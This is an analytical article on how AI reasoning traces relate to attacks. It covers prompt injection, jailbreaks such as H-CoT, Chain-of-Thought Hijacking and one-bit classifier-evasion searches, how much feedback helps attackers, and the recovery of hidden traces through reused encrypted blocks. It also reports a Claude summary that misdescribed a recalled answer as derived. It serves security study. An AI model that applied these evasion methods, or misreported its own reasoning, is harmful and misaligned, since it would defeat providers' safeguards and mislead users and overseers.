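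The experiments used one benchmark for each of three threats. For prompt injection, they used 500 prompts from SEP, each containing a main task and some data with an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. For prompt extraction, they used the 570 prompts of TensorTrust, in which a user tries to obtain a secret passcode. For harmful requests, they used 450 prompts from SORRY-Bench, covering 45 categories. Robustness here means the share of prompts on which the model ignored the instruction, kept the passcode secret, or refused the request.

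When Wu and colleagues scored only the final answers, the results resembled OpenAI's. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B's robustness rose from about 35% to 75% against prompt injection and from around 60% to 80% against prompt extraction. On harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's robustness stayed near 70% throughout. Wu and colleagues had added explicit rules to the injection and extraction prompts, such as an instruction not to obey anything in the data. They credit the gains mainly to the model having time to recognize and apply those rules.

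The starting point of 35% may exaggerate the improvement. Answering after 100 tokens is unusual for a model that normally reasons for thousands, so part of the gain could come from no longer interrupting it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating different uses of inference-time compute as a single "budget", and OpenAI's researchers requested more effort, whereas Wu and colleagues cut traces off or forced them to continue. Both interventions helped, which is more informative than the size of either effect.

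Later experiments on other models have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies harmful goals whose parts are scattered through a long text. Across three levels of reasoning effort, the share of safe responses rose from 7% to 60%, then 76%, while failures to recognize the harmful goal fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning plausibly helped here because the model had to infer the goal before it could refuse.

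The gain was much smaller in *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which trains a language model to hijack AI agents through prompt injection. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, its attacker succeeded on 19.4% of single attempts at low reasoning effort and 17.6% at high effort. With ten attempts per goal, it succeeded on 48.4% and 43.6% of goals. The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each effort level, and an attacker trained against high effort might have removed this difference. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) found no steady trend for GPT-5. Its attack succeeded on 14% of goals with minimal reasoning, 23% with low and none with medium.

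Reasoning can also make prompt injection worse. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), switching on Qwen-Flash's reasoning raised attack success in nearly all scenarios. In a banking scenario, the success rate of one simple attack rose from 33% to 66%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complex injected goals but no better at detecting them. OpenAI's researchers had seen a mild form of this when o1 needed some reasoning before it could do the multiplication by seven that the attacker wanted.

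Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each major model. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that attackers with 100 attempts succeeded in 21.7% of cases when the model reasoned and 14.8% when it did not. Anthropic had seen the opposite in earlier models, and it did not find this pattern in its other tests of Opus 4.6. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, allows a wider comparison. The table gives the share of individual injection attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards, first with reasoning and then without.

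| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.70% / 4.30% |

Reasoning cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by more than half in coding but raised them by about three quarters in the browser. For Opus 5, it made little difference in any environment. Anthropic used a different attacker in each environment, so the opposite effects for Opus 4.8 may be due to the attacks as much as the tasks. Even so, the results show that more reasoning does not always make a model safer.

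*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers one explanation for the uneven results. In experiments on models that process images and text, extra inference-time compute helped most when the model was already fairly robust, for example through adversarial training. What the model reasons about also matters, so a long trace that deals only with the task may offer no protection. On one set of disguised harmful requests, *RAPO* (2026) found that sentences about safety made up 27.9% of the reasoning when the model refused and 15.7% when the jailbreak worked.

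For harmful requests, whether the model will refuse may be determined before the reasoning begins. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight models. A simple classifier could predict from a model's internal state at the first token of the trace whether the final answer would be a refusal, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the outcome did change, models mostly made fewer errors of one kind and more of another. Three of them complied with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, and the fourth did the reverse.

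An agent's response to a prompt injection seems to depend more on its reasoning than its response to a harmful request does. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in an agent's behavior is already fixed once the agent has read the injected instruction. Turning on reasoning lowered that share by 24 percentage points. This greater dependence on reasoning could explain why longer reasoning helped Wu and colleagues' models against injections but not against harmful requests, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

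### Counting what the trace contains

Wu and colleagues then scored the traces, counting a failure whenever a trace contained "malicious tokens", such as the secret passcode, even if the final answer was safe. The trend reversed, and robustness fell as reasoning got longer. They call this an inverse scaling law. For R1-Qwen-14B, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000, and robustness to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%. The models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

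The direction of the result follows almost entirely from the scoring. With budget forcing, a trace of 16,000 tokens begins just as a trace of 100 tokens would, and then continues. If the passcode appears in the first 100 tokens, it is still there at the end. Apart from sampling noise, a score that counts any appearance can stay level or get worse with length, but it cannot improve. The experiment therefore measured how fast robustness would fall under this definition, and could not have found that it rises. (Harmful requests are a partial exception, because a grader's verdict on a whole text can change as the text grows.)

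An example from OpenAI's appendix shows how much the two scores can differ. A many-shot attack with 22 examples was meant to make o1 answer 42 when asked for 66 × 53. In its trace, the model mentions 42 several times and considers whether to give that answer. It then returns to the instruction to ignore the tagged text, does the multiplication and arrives at 3,498. The attack failed if judged by the answer, but a search of the trace for "42" would count it as a success.

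The same can happen on SEP. Each of its planted questions has a "witness", a word that shows the model answered it, such as "paper" for a question about what a book is primarily made of. A model could write that word while reasoning about why it should not answer. On TensorTrust, a cautious model might repeat the passcode in a reminder to keep it secret. Averaged over all 12 models, answers became more robust to these two threats as the traces became worse, so at least some of the bad text in the traces must have come from reasoning that led to a safe answer.

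### The bound and its assumption

Wu and colleagues support their finding with a short piece of probability. Suppose that each token of the trace, whatever came before it, has at least a probability p of being malicious. Then the chance that a given token is harmless is at most 1 − p, and the chance that all L tokens are harmless is at most (1 − p)ᴸ. So

P(at least one malicious token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

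With p = 0.0001, or one token in 10,000, the right-hand side is about 1% at 100 tokens, 10% at 1,000 and 80% at 16,000. As L grows, it approaches 100%, however small p is.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on p being above zero at every step. As a rough check, about 10% of R1-Qwen-14B's traces failed within 100 tokens, an average risk of 0.1% per token. At that rate, only about one trace in 20 million would still be clean after 16,000 tokens. If just under 20% were in fact still clean, the average risk after the first 100 tokens was only about 0.01%. Either the risk fell after the opening, or some prompts were much more likely than others to produce bad text. The risk was therefore not constant, although a minimum of p = 0.0001 would still be consistent with both figures.

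Other work suggests that the risk depends heavily on what the model has already written. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that in unsafe outputs the risk was concentrated near the end. *HarmThoughts* (2026) describes some models that override their safety constraints gradually and others that switch abruptly to harmful planning. When Ri and colleagues cut traces off after a fifth of their length and sampled several answers from the same beginning, those answers were mostly consistent in whether they refused.

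If a model can reach a point after which it will never write anything malicious, then p is zero, and so is the lower bound on the probability of failure. If this happens on 70% of prompts, no more than 30% of traces can fail, however long they become. Ri and colleagues' results do not prove that such a point exists, because the study judged answers rather than traces, and a trace that leads to a refusal can still include harmful details.

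### When the trace itself is what the attacker wants

A visible trace can help an attacker in two ways. It can leak output the attacker wants, such as a passcode or dangerous instructions. It can also give feedback, showing why an attempt failed so the attacker can improve the next one. Wu and colleagues measured leaked output.

They point out that the importance of hiding the trace depends on the threat. In prompt extraction, a passcode in a visible trace is a breach because the attacker can read it. In harmful requests, the trace may hold step-by-step instructions even if the answer is a refusal. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to control the model's final output, so he gains little from bad text that stays in the trace. But the steepest drop they report, from 90% to below 20%, was in prompt injection, where hiding the trace matters least.

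Reasoning traces do leak harmful information. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, includes a case in which Qwen3-8B wrote in its trace detailed ways to evade a drug test, then refused to help. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that unsafe content was more severe on average in the trace than in the answer for every model it evaluated, including models accessed through an API. In such cases, hiding the trace keeps harmful text from the attacker.

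Traces can also be better than the answers that follow them. *Chain of Risk* calls these "escape" cases. In one test of DeepSeek R1, *Safety Context Injection* (2026) measured a toxicity score of 3.28 for the reasoning and 4.19 for the final output. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressured models to abandon correct answers. When Qwen3-32B first gave in, its trace still reached the correct answer about half the time. Hiding the trace does not prevent these failures. Studies that score only traces can miss them, and studies that score only answers miss leaks.

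### Tool calls inside the trace

Hiding the trace also does not help when a model can act while it is still reasoning, because a tool call takes effect whether or not the attacker can read it. A model that calls a tool partway through its trace may send a message or unlock a door before it has written any answer.

Wu and colleagues simulated this danger with LLM-PIEval, a set of 750 prompt injections meant to trigger a particular tool call. Their open-weight models could not use tools during reasoning, so the researchers told them in the prompt that they could and gave them a format for tool calls. They then checked the traces for unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% with 100 reasoning tokens to about 87% with 8,000.

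This part of their evidence bears most directly on the risk to real systems with hidden traces, but it is preliminary. The models wrote calls in a format they had just learned from the prompt, and a model trained to use tools might be more careful or more easily led. As before, the scoring favors shorter traces, since a longer trace leaves more room for a call. That is fair here because a single unsafe call can do damage even if the model later reconsiders.

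### The trace as feedback

Wu and colleagues used benchmarks whose malicious prompts were all fixed in advance, and they examined the traces only to score them. Their inverse scaling law therefore does not show whether an attacker who could read the traces would find better inputs. One could measure this by running the same adaptive attacker twice against the same model with the same query budget, showing it the traces in only one run, and comparing how often it succeeds, judged by the model's final answers or actions.

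Feedback could matter for all three threats, including prompt injection. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page will not normally see the trace of the agent that reads them, but he can rehearse the attack on the same model from his own account. A visible trace might then show him whether the model noticed the instructions and why it declined to follow them. In the multiplication example, the trace would show that o1 had fallen back on the rule about tagged text.

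How much an attacker could learn from a trace is uncertain, because it can suggest hesitation that doesn't affect the outcome. Ri and colleagues looked for places where a model's reasoning swung between refusing and complying. They cut the trace before and after each swing and generated 100 answers from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no significant difference to the final decision, so an attacker who took them as signs of weakness would often waste queries. Traces from agents under prompt injection have a similar problem. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* reports that the agent discussed the injection early in most of the runs in which it obeyed and in nearly half of those in which it resisted, so an early mention shows only that the agent had noticed the injection.

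Some passages carry useful information. Among the swings that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the decision in the direction the text implied. An attacker who could identify those passages would know which arguments had moved the model, but would first have to separate them from a much larger number that had not.

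## How much does an attacker lose when the trace is hidden?

If a provider hides its reasoning traces and changes nothing else, an attacker can keep using jailbreaks that already work and loses only the traces' help in finding new ones.

With s(x) again as the probability that input x succeeds, let

S = {x : s(x) ≥ 0.5}

be the set of inputs that work at least half the time. Hiding the trace leaves S unchanged and can only raise the number of queries it takes to find a member of S. Any protection this gives ends once somebody publishes a working prompt, because using a member of S takes only about two tries.

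Hiding the trace does hinder an attacker who wants its text, unless he can recover it. Panfilov and colleagues extracted harmful information from a hidden trace of Claude Opus 4.8 when the visible answer was harmless.

### What feedback is worth in a simple search

Suppose an attack prompt has three parts, such as its pretext, wording and format, and works only if all three are right. The attacker can change each part separately, and for each part, 1 in 100 random candidates is good enough, whatever the other two parts are.

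If he learns only whether the whole prompt passed or failed, he has to get all three parts right at once. The chance of that is (1/100)³, or 1 in 1,000,000, so the search takes about 1,000,000 tries on average. A prompt with two good parts fails in the same way as a prompt with none, so he can't tell when he is close.

Now suppose the attacker can see which parts passed, perhaps by reading the trace. He can search for a pretext that passes, which takes 100 tries on average, then keep it and do the same for the wording and the format, for a total of about 300 tries. If he instead varies all three parts at once and keeps each one as soon as it passes, he needs only about 183.

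The difference matters most when the provider limits the number of queries. With 1,000 queries and pass-or-fail feedback, his chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

An attacker who gets feedback on each part succeeds if at least three of 1,000 tries are hits. Each try has a 1% chance, so this happens 99.7% of the time. Depending on the feedback, a tester could report that attacks on the same model with the same set S almost never work or almost always work. With 1,000,000 queries, even the attacker with pass-or-fail feedback has a 63% chance of success.

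If a prompt has k parts and 1 candidate in m is good enough for each, the search takes about mᵏ tries without feedback on individual parts and about k·m with it. A single part takes the same number of tries either way, but two parts with m = 100 take about 10,000 tries without feedback and 200 with it. A visible trace therefore helps most when an attacker faces several separate obstacles and can tell from the trace which ones they have cleared.

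### Where real attacks depart from the example

Two problems reduce the value of seeing the trace. First, real obstacles are seldom independent. New wording that gets past one check may make the pretext less believable, so the attacker has to return to a part he thought was finished. Second, traces give less reliable feedback than the example assumes. Ri and colleagues found that most of the apparent changes of mind in a trace had no significant effect on the final decision, so an attacker who trusts these changes will keep bad parts and discard good ones.

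Attackers also rarely start from random candidates, because they can borrow from published jailbreaks or practice on an open-weight model. An attacker who begins with two of the three parts already right needs about 100 more tries whether or not he can see the trace.

An attacker who cannot see the trace still learns more than whether an attempt worked, because refusals, summaries and the amount billed also provide information. The attacker can also get partial feedback by testing easier versions of the request. But some goals may have no working prompt, in which case more feedback won't help.

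Most of the evidence on how much these complications matter comes from attacks that differ in more than their access to the trace.

### An attack built from displayed reasoning

In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked models using the reasoning those models displayed. They wrote a benchmark, Malicious-Educator, of 50 requests for criminal methods in ten areas, each presented as material for a course or professional training. The attack adds an imitation of the target model's reasoning to the request, which encourages the model to do the task instead of checking whether it should. The researchers made five or ten attempts at each request, depending on the model, and measured the share of attempts that produced harmful content.

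| Model | Source of the imitated reasoning | Success without the attack | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | o1 | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | o1 | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly its own | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Mostly its own | 91.6% | 100% |

Kuo and colleagues report that refusal rates dropped from 98% to below 2% in some cases for OpenAI's models, and from around 20% to 4% for DeepSeek-R1. The attacker gained little on the last two models in the table because they had already complied with most requests.

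These results show that displayed reasoning can help an attacker, but they are weaker evidence that hiding it would have stopped the attack. Kuo and colleagues tested o1 and o1-pro through ChatGPT, which showed only summaries of the reasoning, so the largest gains in the table came from models whose provider was already hiding their traces. The version of o3-mini they tested displayed no reasoning, and attacks using text borrowed from o1 still succeeded 98.0% of the time. They describe the o3-mini results as lower than o1's, but their averages are higher for o3-mini.

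At least against o1, the displayed reasoning was more useful to the attacker as a style to copy than as an explanation of why an attempt had failed. The attack succeeded when it imitated the passages in which the model worked on the task. Providers might worry most about the passages in which a model considers its safety policy, since these could show an attacker what to argue against, but o1 still refused when the researchers rewrote those passages to claim that the request was allowed.

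The study did not attack any model with and without its displayed reasoning. Its closest comparison is with two existing attacks that use no traces. The better of them, SelfCipher, succeeded on 32.0% of attempts against o1 and 75.4% against o3-mini. Those attacks differ from H-CoT in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the trace. A better control would have been imitation reasoning written by someone who had never seen o1's. Kuo and colleagues advise providers to hide reasoning about safety, but they also warn that the attack transfers between models and that hiding this reasoning would not be enough.

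OpenAI's own practice is further evidence that traces help attackers. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker OpenAI built to test its browser agent, a model that reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning that rewards successful attacks. Before it settles on an injection, it can try the text in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning trace and actions. OpenAI says this feedback is richer than a single pass or fail, and that access to traces hidden from outsiders gives its attacker "an asymmetric advantage".

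A company that wants to find weaknesses before outsiders do has good reason to use the feedback that works best, so OpenAI's choice to use the traces is some evidence that they help. But OpenAI did not report success rates with and without them. The simulator also returns the agent's actions, many of which an outside attacker can watch by running the agent from his own account. Some of the advantage may therefore come from seeing the actions, or from being able to rehearse the attack.

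### Learning which safeguard stopped the attack

Commercial models often have one classifier that screens the request and another that screens the answer. An attack has to get past both classifiers and the model itself. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker gains from knowing which of the three blocked an attempt. The researchers came from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

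The researchers built their own safeguards around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and tested them with ClearHarm, a collection of requests whose answers could cause severe harm. An existing attack, which rephrases requests to make them more persuasive, succeeded on none of them. The new attack targeted the safeguards one at a time. When the attacker could tell which stage had blocked a request, it succeeded on 71% of the requests, with up to 40 rephrasings of each.

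The researchers also considered an attacker who cannot tell where he was blocked. He builds an imitation of the safeguards on his own computers, develops the attack there and then sends it to the real system. This attack succeeded on 33% of requests, and its only queries to the target were the 40 rephrasings.

The effect of losing the feedback could be larger or smaller than the drop of 38 percentage points, from 71% to 33%, because the two attacks also differed in other ways. The transferred attack used full access to the imitation's weights and took 15 hours of GPU time to develop, compared with 507 for the other. More computing time might have improved it. On the other hand, the researchers saved time by testing candidates on the target's individual components before choosing which to transfer, which this attacker could not have done.

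The experiment didn't directly test the effect of hiding traces, because the researchers had switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, but it does show that attackers can get partial feedback from other parts of a system. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the Claude Opus 4 API disclosed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could work this out for GPT-5 from other signs. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running every stage even after one has blocked the request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which one did. If a provider hides its traces but its refusals show which component blocked the request, attackers may still have the more useful of the two sources of feedback.

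The obstacles were not fully independent. The text that evaded the classifiers also distracted the model, and against Qwen3-14B without safeguards, the combined attack was less effective than rephrasing alone.

### Attacks that do not read the trace

The attack in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) places a harmful request after a long stretch of harmless puzzle-solving. On 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful tasks, its success rate was 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against OpenAI's o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. An auxiliary language model wrote and revised the prompts using feedback on whether the target refused each attempt and how long it reasoned, but did not use the text of the trace.

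Zhao and colleagues also ran H-CoT on the same four models. It succeeded on 60% to 66% of requests against three of them and 11% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The puzzle attack, which doesn't use the text of the trace, was much stronger than H-CoT, which is built from displayed reasoning. Reading traces might still have helped an attacker improve the puzzle attack or find it sooner, but by 2025 attackers could reach success rates of nearly 100% on some commercial models without them.

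The length feedback matters here because customers can still get it from the bill when the provider hides the trace. Zhao and colleagues did not test the attack without it, so it is unclear whether the attack needs it.

Their explanation for the attack's success has nothing to do with visibility. Inside Qwen3-14B they found a signal that predicts refusal, and it weakened as the puzzle reasoning grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. When they removed the signal directly, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 11% to 91%. If commercial models have the same weakness, it is there whether or not the provider displays the trace. (The figures that Fortune reported came from a preliminary experiment on a different open-weight model, without the puzzle attack.)

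The attack was less effective on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, where it succeeded on 72% of 50 requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort.

*SAGE-CoT*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, describes an attack designed for models that hide their traces. The attack disguises a harmful request as a decoding exercise and has the target model write detailed instructions for solving it. On 50 requests from the AdvBench benchmark, it succeeded on 90% against o3-mini and 56% against GPT-5, both of which hid their traces. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper's summary gives 96% and its results table 94%. On StrongREJECT, which penalizes answers that sound compliant but contain nothing useful, success against GPT-5 dropped to 33%.

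One of its experiments suggests why an attacker may not need the trace. When the researchers replaced the instructions written by the target with their own, the attack's success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 88.9% to 48.1%. The target's ordinary answers had apparently supplied material suited to that model. Kuo and colleagues had obtained such material from displayed reasoning. But the researchers' instructions were also much shorter and simpler, so their quality may explain some of the drop.

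An attacker can also develop the attack on a different model. In *BrainwashedLLM*, Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to write reasoning that contains no refusals or safety advice. They then gave this text to four larger open-weight models as though it were the beginning of those models' own reasoning. They received no feedback from the larger models while developing the attack. The share of requests for which at least one of five attempts succeeded was as follows:

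| Target | Ordinary harmful prompt | Reasoning from the small model | H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 88% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 48% | 90% | 98% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 22% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24% | 74% | 90% |

H-CoT, which used reasoning taken from the target itself, did better by between 0 and 16 percentage points. The researchers ran each attack on different requests, so this difference is not a useful estimate of what access to the target's own traces adds.

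The result does not apply directly to the large commercial APIs. The attack needs to insert text where the target's reasoning begins, which is possible with an open-weight model. Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues exclude models such as OpenAI's o-series because an attacker cannot write into their traces. This restriction is separate from hiding the trace, since a provider could let everyone read the trace and still prevent them from writing into it. H-CoT instead placed its imitation reasoning in the ordinary prompt, and this worked on o3-mini.

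### Attacking with one bit of feedback

The hardest case for an attacker is a system that reveals only whether it blocked a request. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at AISI, developed an automated attack for this case. The attack uses one bit of information per query, whether the classifier flagged the exchange. It targeted the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI used to block dangerous questions about biology.

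Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers system had been difficult to break. People competing for rewards of up to $15,000 spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version, and only one of them found a jailbreak that worked on every test question.

With a classifier this strong, nearly every early attempt is flagged, so the attacker cannot tell whether a change has helped. A yes-or-no reply that is "yes" with probability p carries, on average,

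H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. If one attempt in a million succeeds, as in the three-part example, each reply carries about 0.00002 bits. If half the attempts succeed, each reply carries a full bit, which is nearly 47,000 times as much.

The attack moves its queries toward that more informative region. It starts with easier versions of the harmful text and makes them harder as it improves. At each level it looks for test cases that some of its current candidates pass and others fail, since these are most likely to reveal a small improvement. The provider still returns only a yes or no, but the attacker chooses queries for which that answer is informative.

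The researchers tested the attack on questions they had not used to develop it, and scored answers by how many specific technical details they contained. Against the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and basic additional prompting raised it to 68%. Against GPT-5's input classifier, the average reached 75.6%.

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, its public account of the work, reports costs of about $330 for 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and $210 for 800,000 queries to OpenAI's. At those prices per query, the million tries in the three-part example would cost about $260 to $500, which would deter few attackers.

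Account bans might be an obstacle. The researchers used accounts that the companies had agreed not to close, and ordinary accounts with so many flagged requests would probably have been banned. If a provider closed every account after 1,000 such requests, the attack on Anthropic's classifiers would need 660 accounts. AISI therefore recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately, and reports that both companies have developed measures against this attack. Skill is another obstacle, since the method took months to develop and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help.

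Withholding feedback can greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs, which helps the provider if it also limits queries. Without a limit, a skilled enough attacker can succeed with a single bit of feedback per query.

The comparison with hidden traces is imperfect because the attack targeted classifiers that were separate from the models. Davies and colleagues got past the models' own refusals with a simple jailbreak that a person had found. AISI says that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. Customers could not see the full traces of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, but people had evidently still found prompts that worked on the models.

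*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the one-bit attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the prompts got past the classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their measured capability. The pass rates count every exchange the classifier failed to block, whether or not it contained a useful harmful answer. The prompt injections in *Climbing the Hill* also succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, a model with hidden traces.

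### The missing comparison

None of these studies reports success rates for the same jailbreak or prompt injection attack on the same model with and without its trace. *SAGE-CoT* comes closest, because its researchers also ran H-CoT in two forms, using real traces for models that showed their reasoning and final answers for models that hid it. H-CoT did better on the models with visible reasoning, and the paper takes this as a sign that the attack depends on traces.

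But the two groups contained different models. OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and GPT-5 hid their traces, while the paper classes DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Qwen3 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro as showing theirs. The second group may have been easier to attack anyway. The paper's six other attacks do not use traces, so their results offer a rough check on this.

| Attack and benchmark | Average success, traces hidden | Average success, traces visible | Difference |
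|---|---|---|---|
| H-CoT, AdvBench | 59% | 85% | 26 points |
| Six other attacks, AdvBench | 33% | 60% | 27 points |
| H-CoT, StrongREJECT | 51% | 73% | 22 points |
| Six other attacks, StrongREJECT | 32% | 43% | 10 points |

On AdvBench, H-CoT's success rate fell no more on the models with hidden traces than the success rates of attacks that never use traces. On StrongREJECT it fell about 12 points more, possibly because H-CoT had to work without the traces. Both results are uncertain because there were only three models in each group and results varied widely between attacks. They are consistent with the trace helping somewhat, but neither is evidence that H-CoT stops working without it. Using final answers instead, H-CoT succeeded on 86% of AdvBench requests against o3-mini.

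Membership inference, a different kind of attack, allows a cleaner comparison. The attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) ran one such attack on traces and then on final answers alone. The attack's score fell from 0.733 to 0.510 on one dataset and from 0.732 to 0.589 on another. Adding the answers to the traces did not help, and compressing the traces weakened the attack, which suggests that a short summary reveals less than the full text.

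Most of the information useful to this attack was in the trace. But this attacker was searching the trace itself for signs of memorized text, so hiding it removes his evidence. Someone developing a jailbreak reads the trace to decide what to try next, and can keep searching without it by using whatever feedback remains. Nobody has yet measured how many more queries that takes.

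## Can hidden traces be recovered?

In 2026, outsiders recovered hidden reasoning traces, apparently almost word for word, from models sold by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies have fixed the flaws that made this possible, and OpenAI reports that attempts now rarely succeed. But encryption alone cannot rule out recovery, because a model has to read its own reasoning to use it and might be induced to repeat whatever it can read.

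### The first warnings

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes several distillation campaigns against Claude. One involved more than 3.4 million requests, and according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*, its operators later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

The cryptographer Matthew Green found the flaw that made recovery practical during a weekend hobby project, while testing the encrypted reasoning blocks that providers send to customers' software. He published the results on May 29 in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Any change to a block produced an error, but OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted unchanged blocks from other conversations, and even from other customers' accounts. Green inferred that each company probably protected all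 its blocks with a single key.

A model might accept a foreign block without using it, and Green usually saw no effect. But in one test GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and when he moved the block to a new conversation on another account, the answer included the number though he hadn't asked for it. He recovered little else, and models he had told to keep something secret mostly did so even after the move.

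Green also showed that some information can leak even if none of the trace's text does. He put a secret into an application's instructions and told the model not to reveal it. The visible answers did not reveal the secret, but the length of the reasoning varied with its value, and he used this to recover eight bits in 80 trials. Response times gave a similar signal. Better encryption would not stop this leak, because it comes from how much reasoning the model does.

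OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce his findings. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. On August 11, Green added to his post that other researchers had turned the idea into a working attack.

### How one model could read another's trace

Those researchers, Panfilov and colleagues, tested the three companies' APIs in early July. A provider can tie an encrypted block to the customer, conversation and model it came from, so that it doesn't work anywhere else. The companies had mostly not done so. Blocks worked in other conversations and for other customers, and many also worked with other models from the same company. This was useful to customers, who could switch models in the middle of a task without losing the earlier reasoning.

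All the Gemini models tested could use one another's traces, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could use those of every earlier generation tested. But no other Anthropic model could use the traces of Claude Fable 5, which suggests that Anthropic could have blocked sharing between its other models too.

Sharing blocks between models did the most damage, because a provider's models are not equally well guarded. The companies had trained their strongest models to refuse requests for their reasoning, but some of their cheaper models could read the same blocks and were easier to persuade. Panfilov and colleagues got these cheaper models to write out the stronger models' traces. A provider that watched only its best model for suspicious requests might have missed this. Decoding 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have cost only about $720.

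Nobody outside the companies had the original traces to compare with the recovered ones, so Panfilov and colleagues checked the length of the recovered traces. They gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and divided the number of recovered tokens by the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, and 82% to 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the reported length. The recovered traces contained about five times as much reasoning as the official summaries.

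Matching lengths make it unlikely that the cheaper model was summarizing or inventing freely, but they can't rule out a close paraphrase. Another of the team's experiments provides better evidence. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks, and the researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 such sessions. In the decoded text from real users' sessions, they found 704 private items, such as names, passwords and keys, and 640 of these also appeared in the readable part of the logs. The decoding model seems to have received only the blocks, so it could hardly have guessed so many correctly.

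The remaining 64 items appeared nowhere in the readable text. Some users may have deleted them before publishing, without knowing that the block held a copy. Because the trace was encrypted, the people whose data it contained could not read it, but anyone who knew of the flaw could.

### What the recovered traces contained

A hidden trace can contain harmful detail even when the answer is safe. When Panfilov and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a reworded HarmBench request about stealing cars, it answered only with advice for car makers on preventing theft, but its trace covered which cars were vulnerable and why. This single demonstration shows that filtering answers is not enough if an attacker can recover the trace. It does not show how often traces contain seriously dangerous material, and much of the information in this one was already well known. The researchers did not test whether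 recovered traces also help an attacker improve a jailbreak that has failed.

They also found what they call a considerable number of summaries that misdescribed the reasoning, though they did not publish a rate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 was solving a geometry problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. According to the summary, the model worked through the triangles, noticed a pattern and set up coordinates. In the recovered trace, the model began by identifying the problem as a known one and stating the correct answer, 60. It then started on the geometry, but soon returned to trying to remember the solution.

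A user who saw only the summary would have thought that the model derived the answer. A summary could also mislead an attacker about why the model refused a request. If the reason in the summary differs from the one in the trace, he may use his queries to fix the wrong part of his prompt.

Even a genuine trace can be hard to follow. Some of the recovered text, especially from OpenAI's models, had missing words and broken grammar, though a patient reader can still follow the main line of thought in the GPT-5 example that the researchers printed. A summary can make such reasoning look more orderly than it was.

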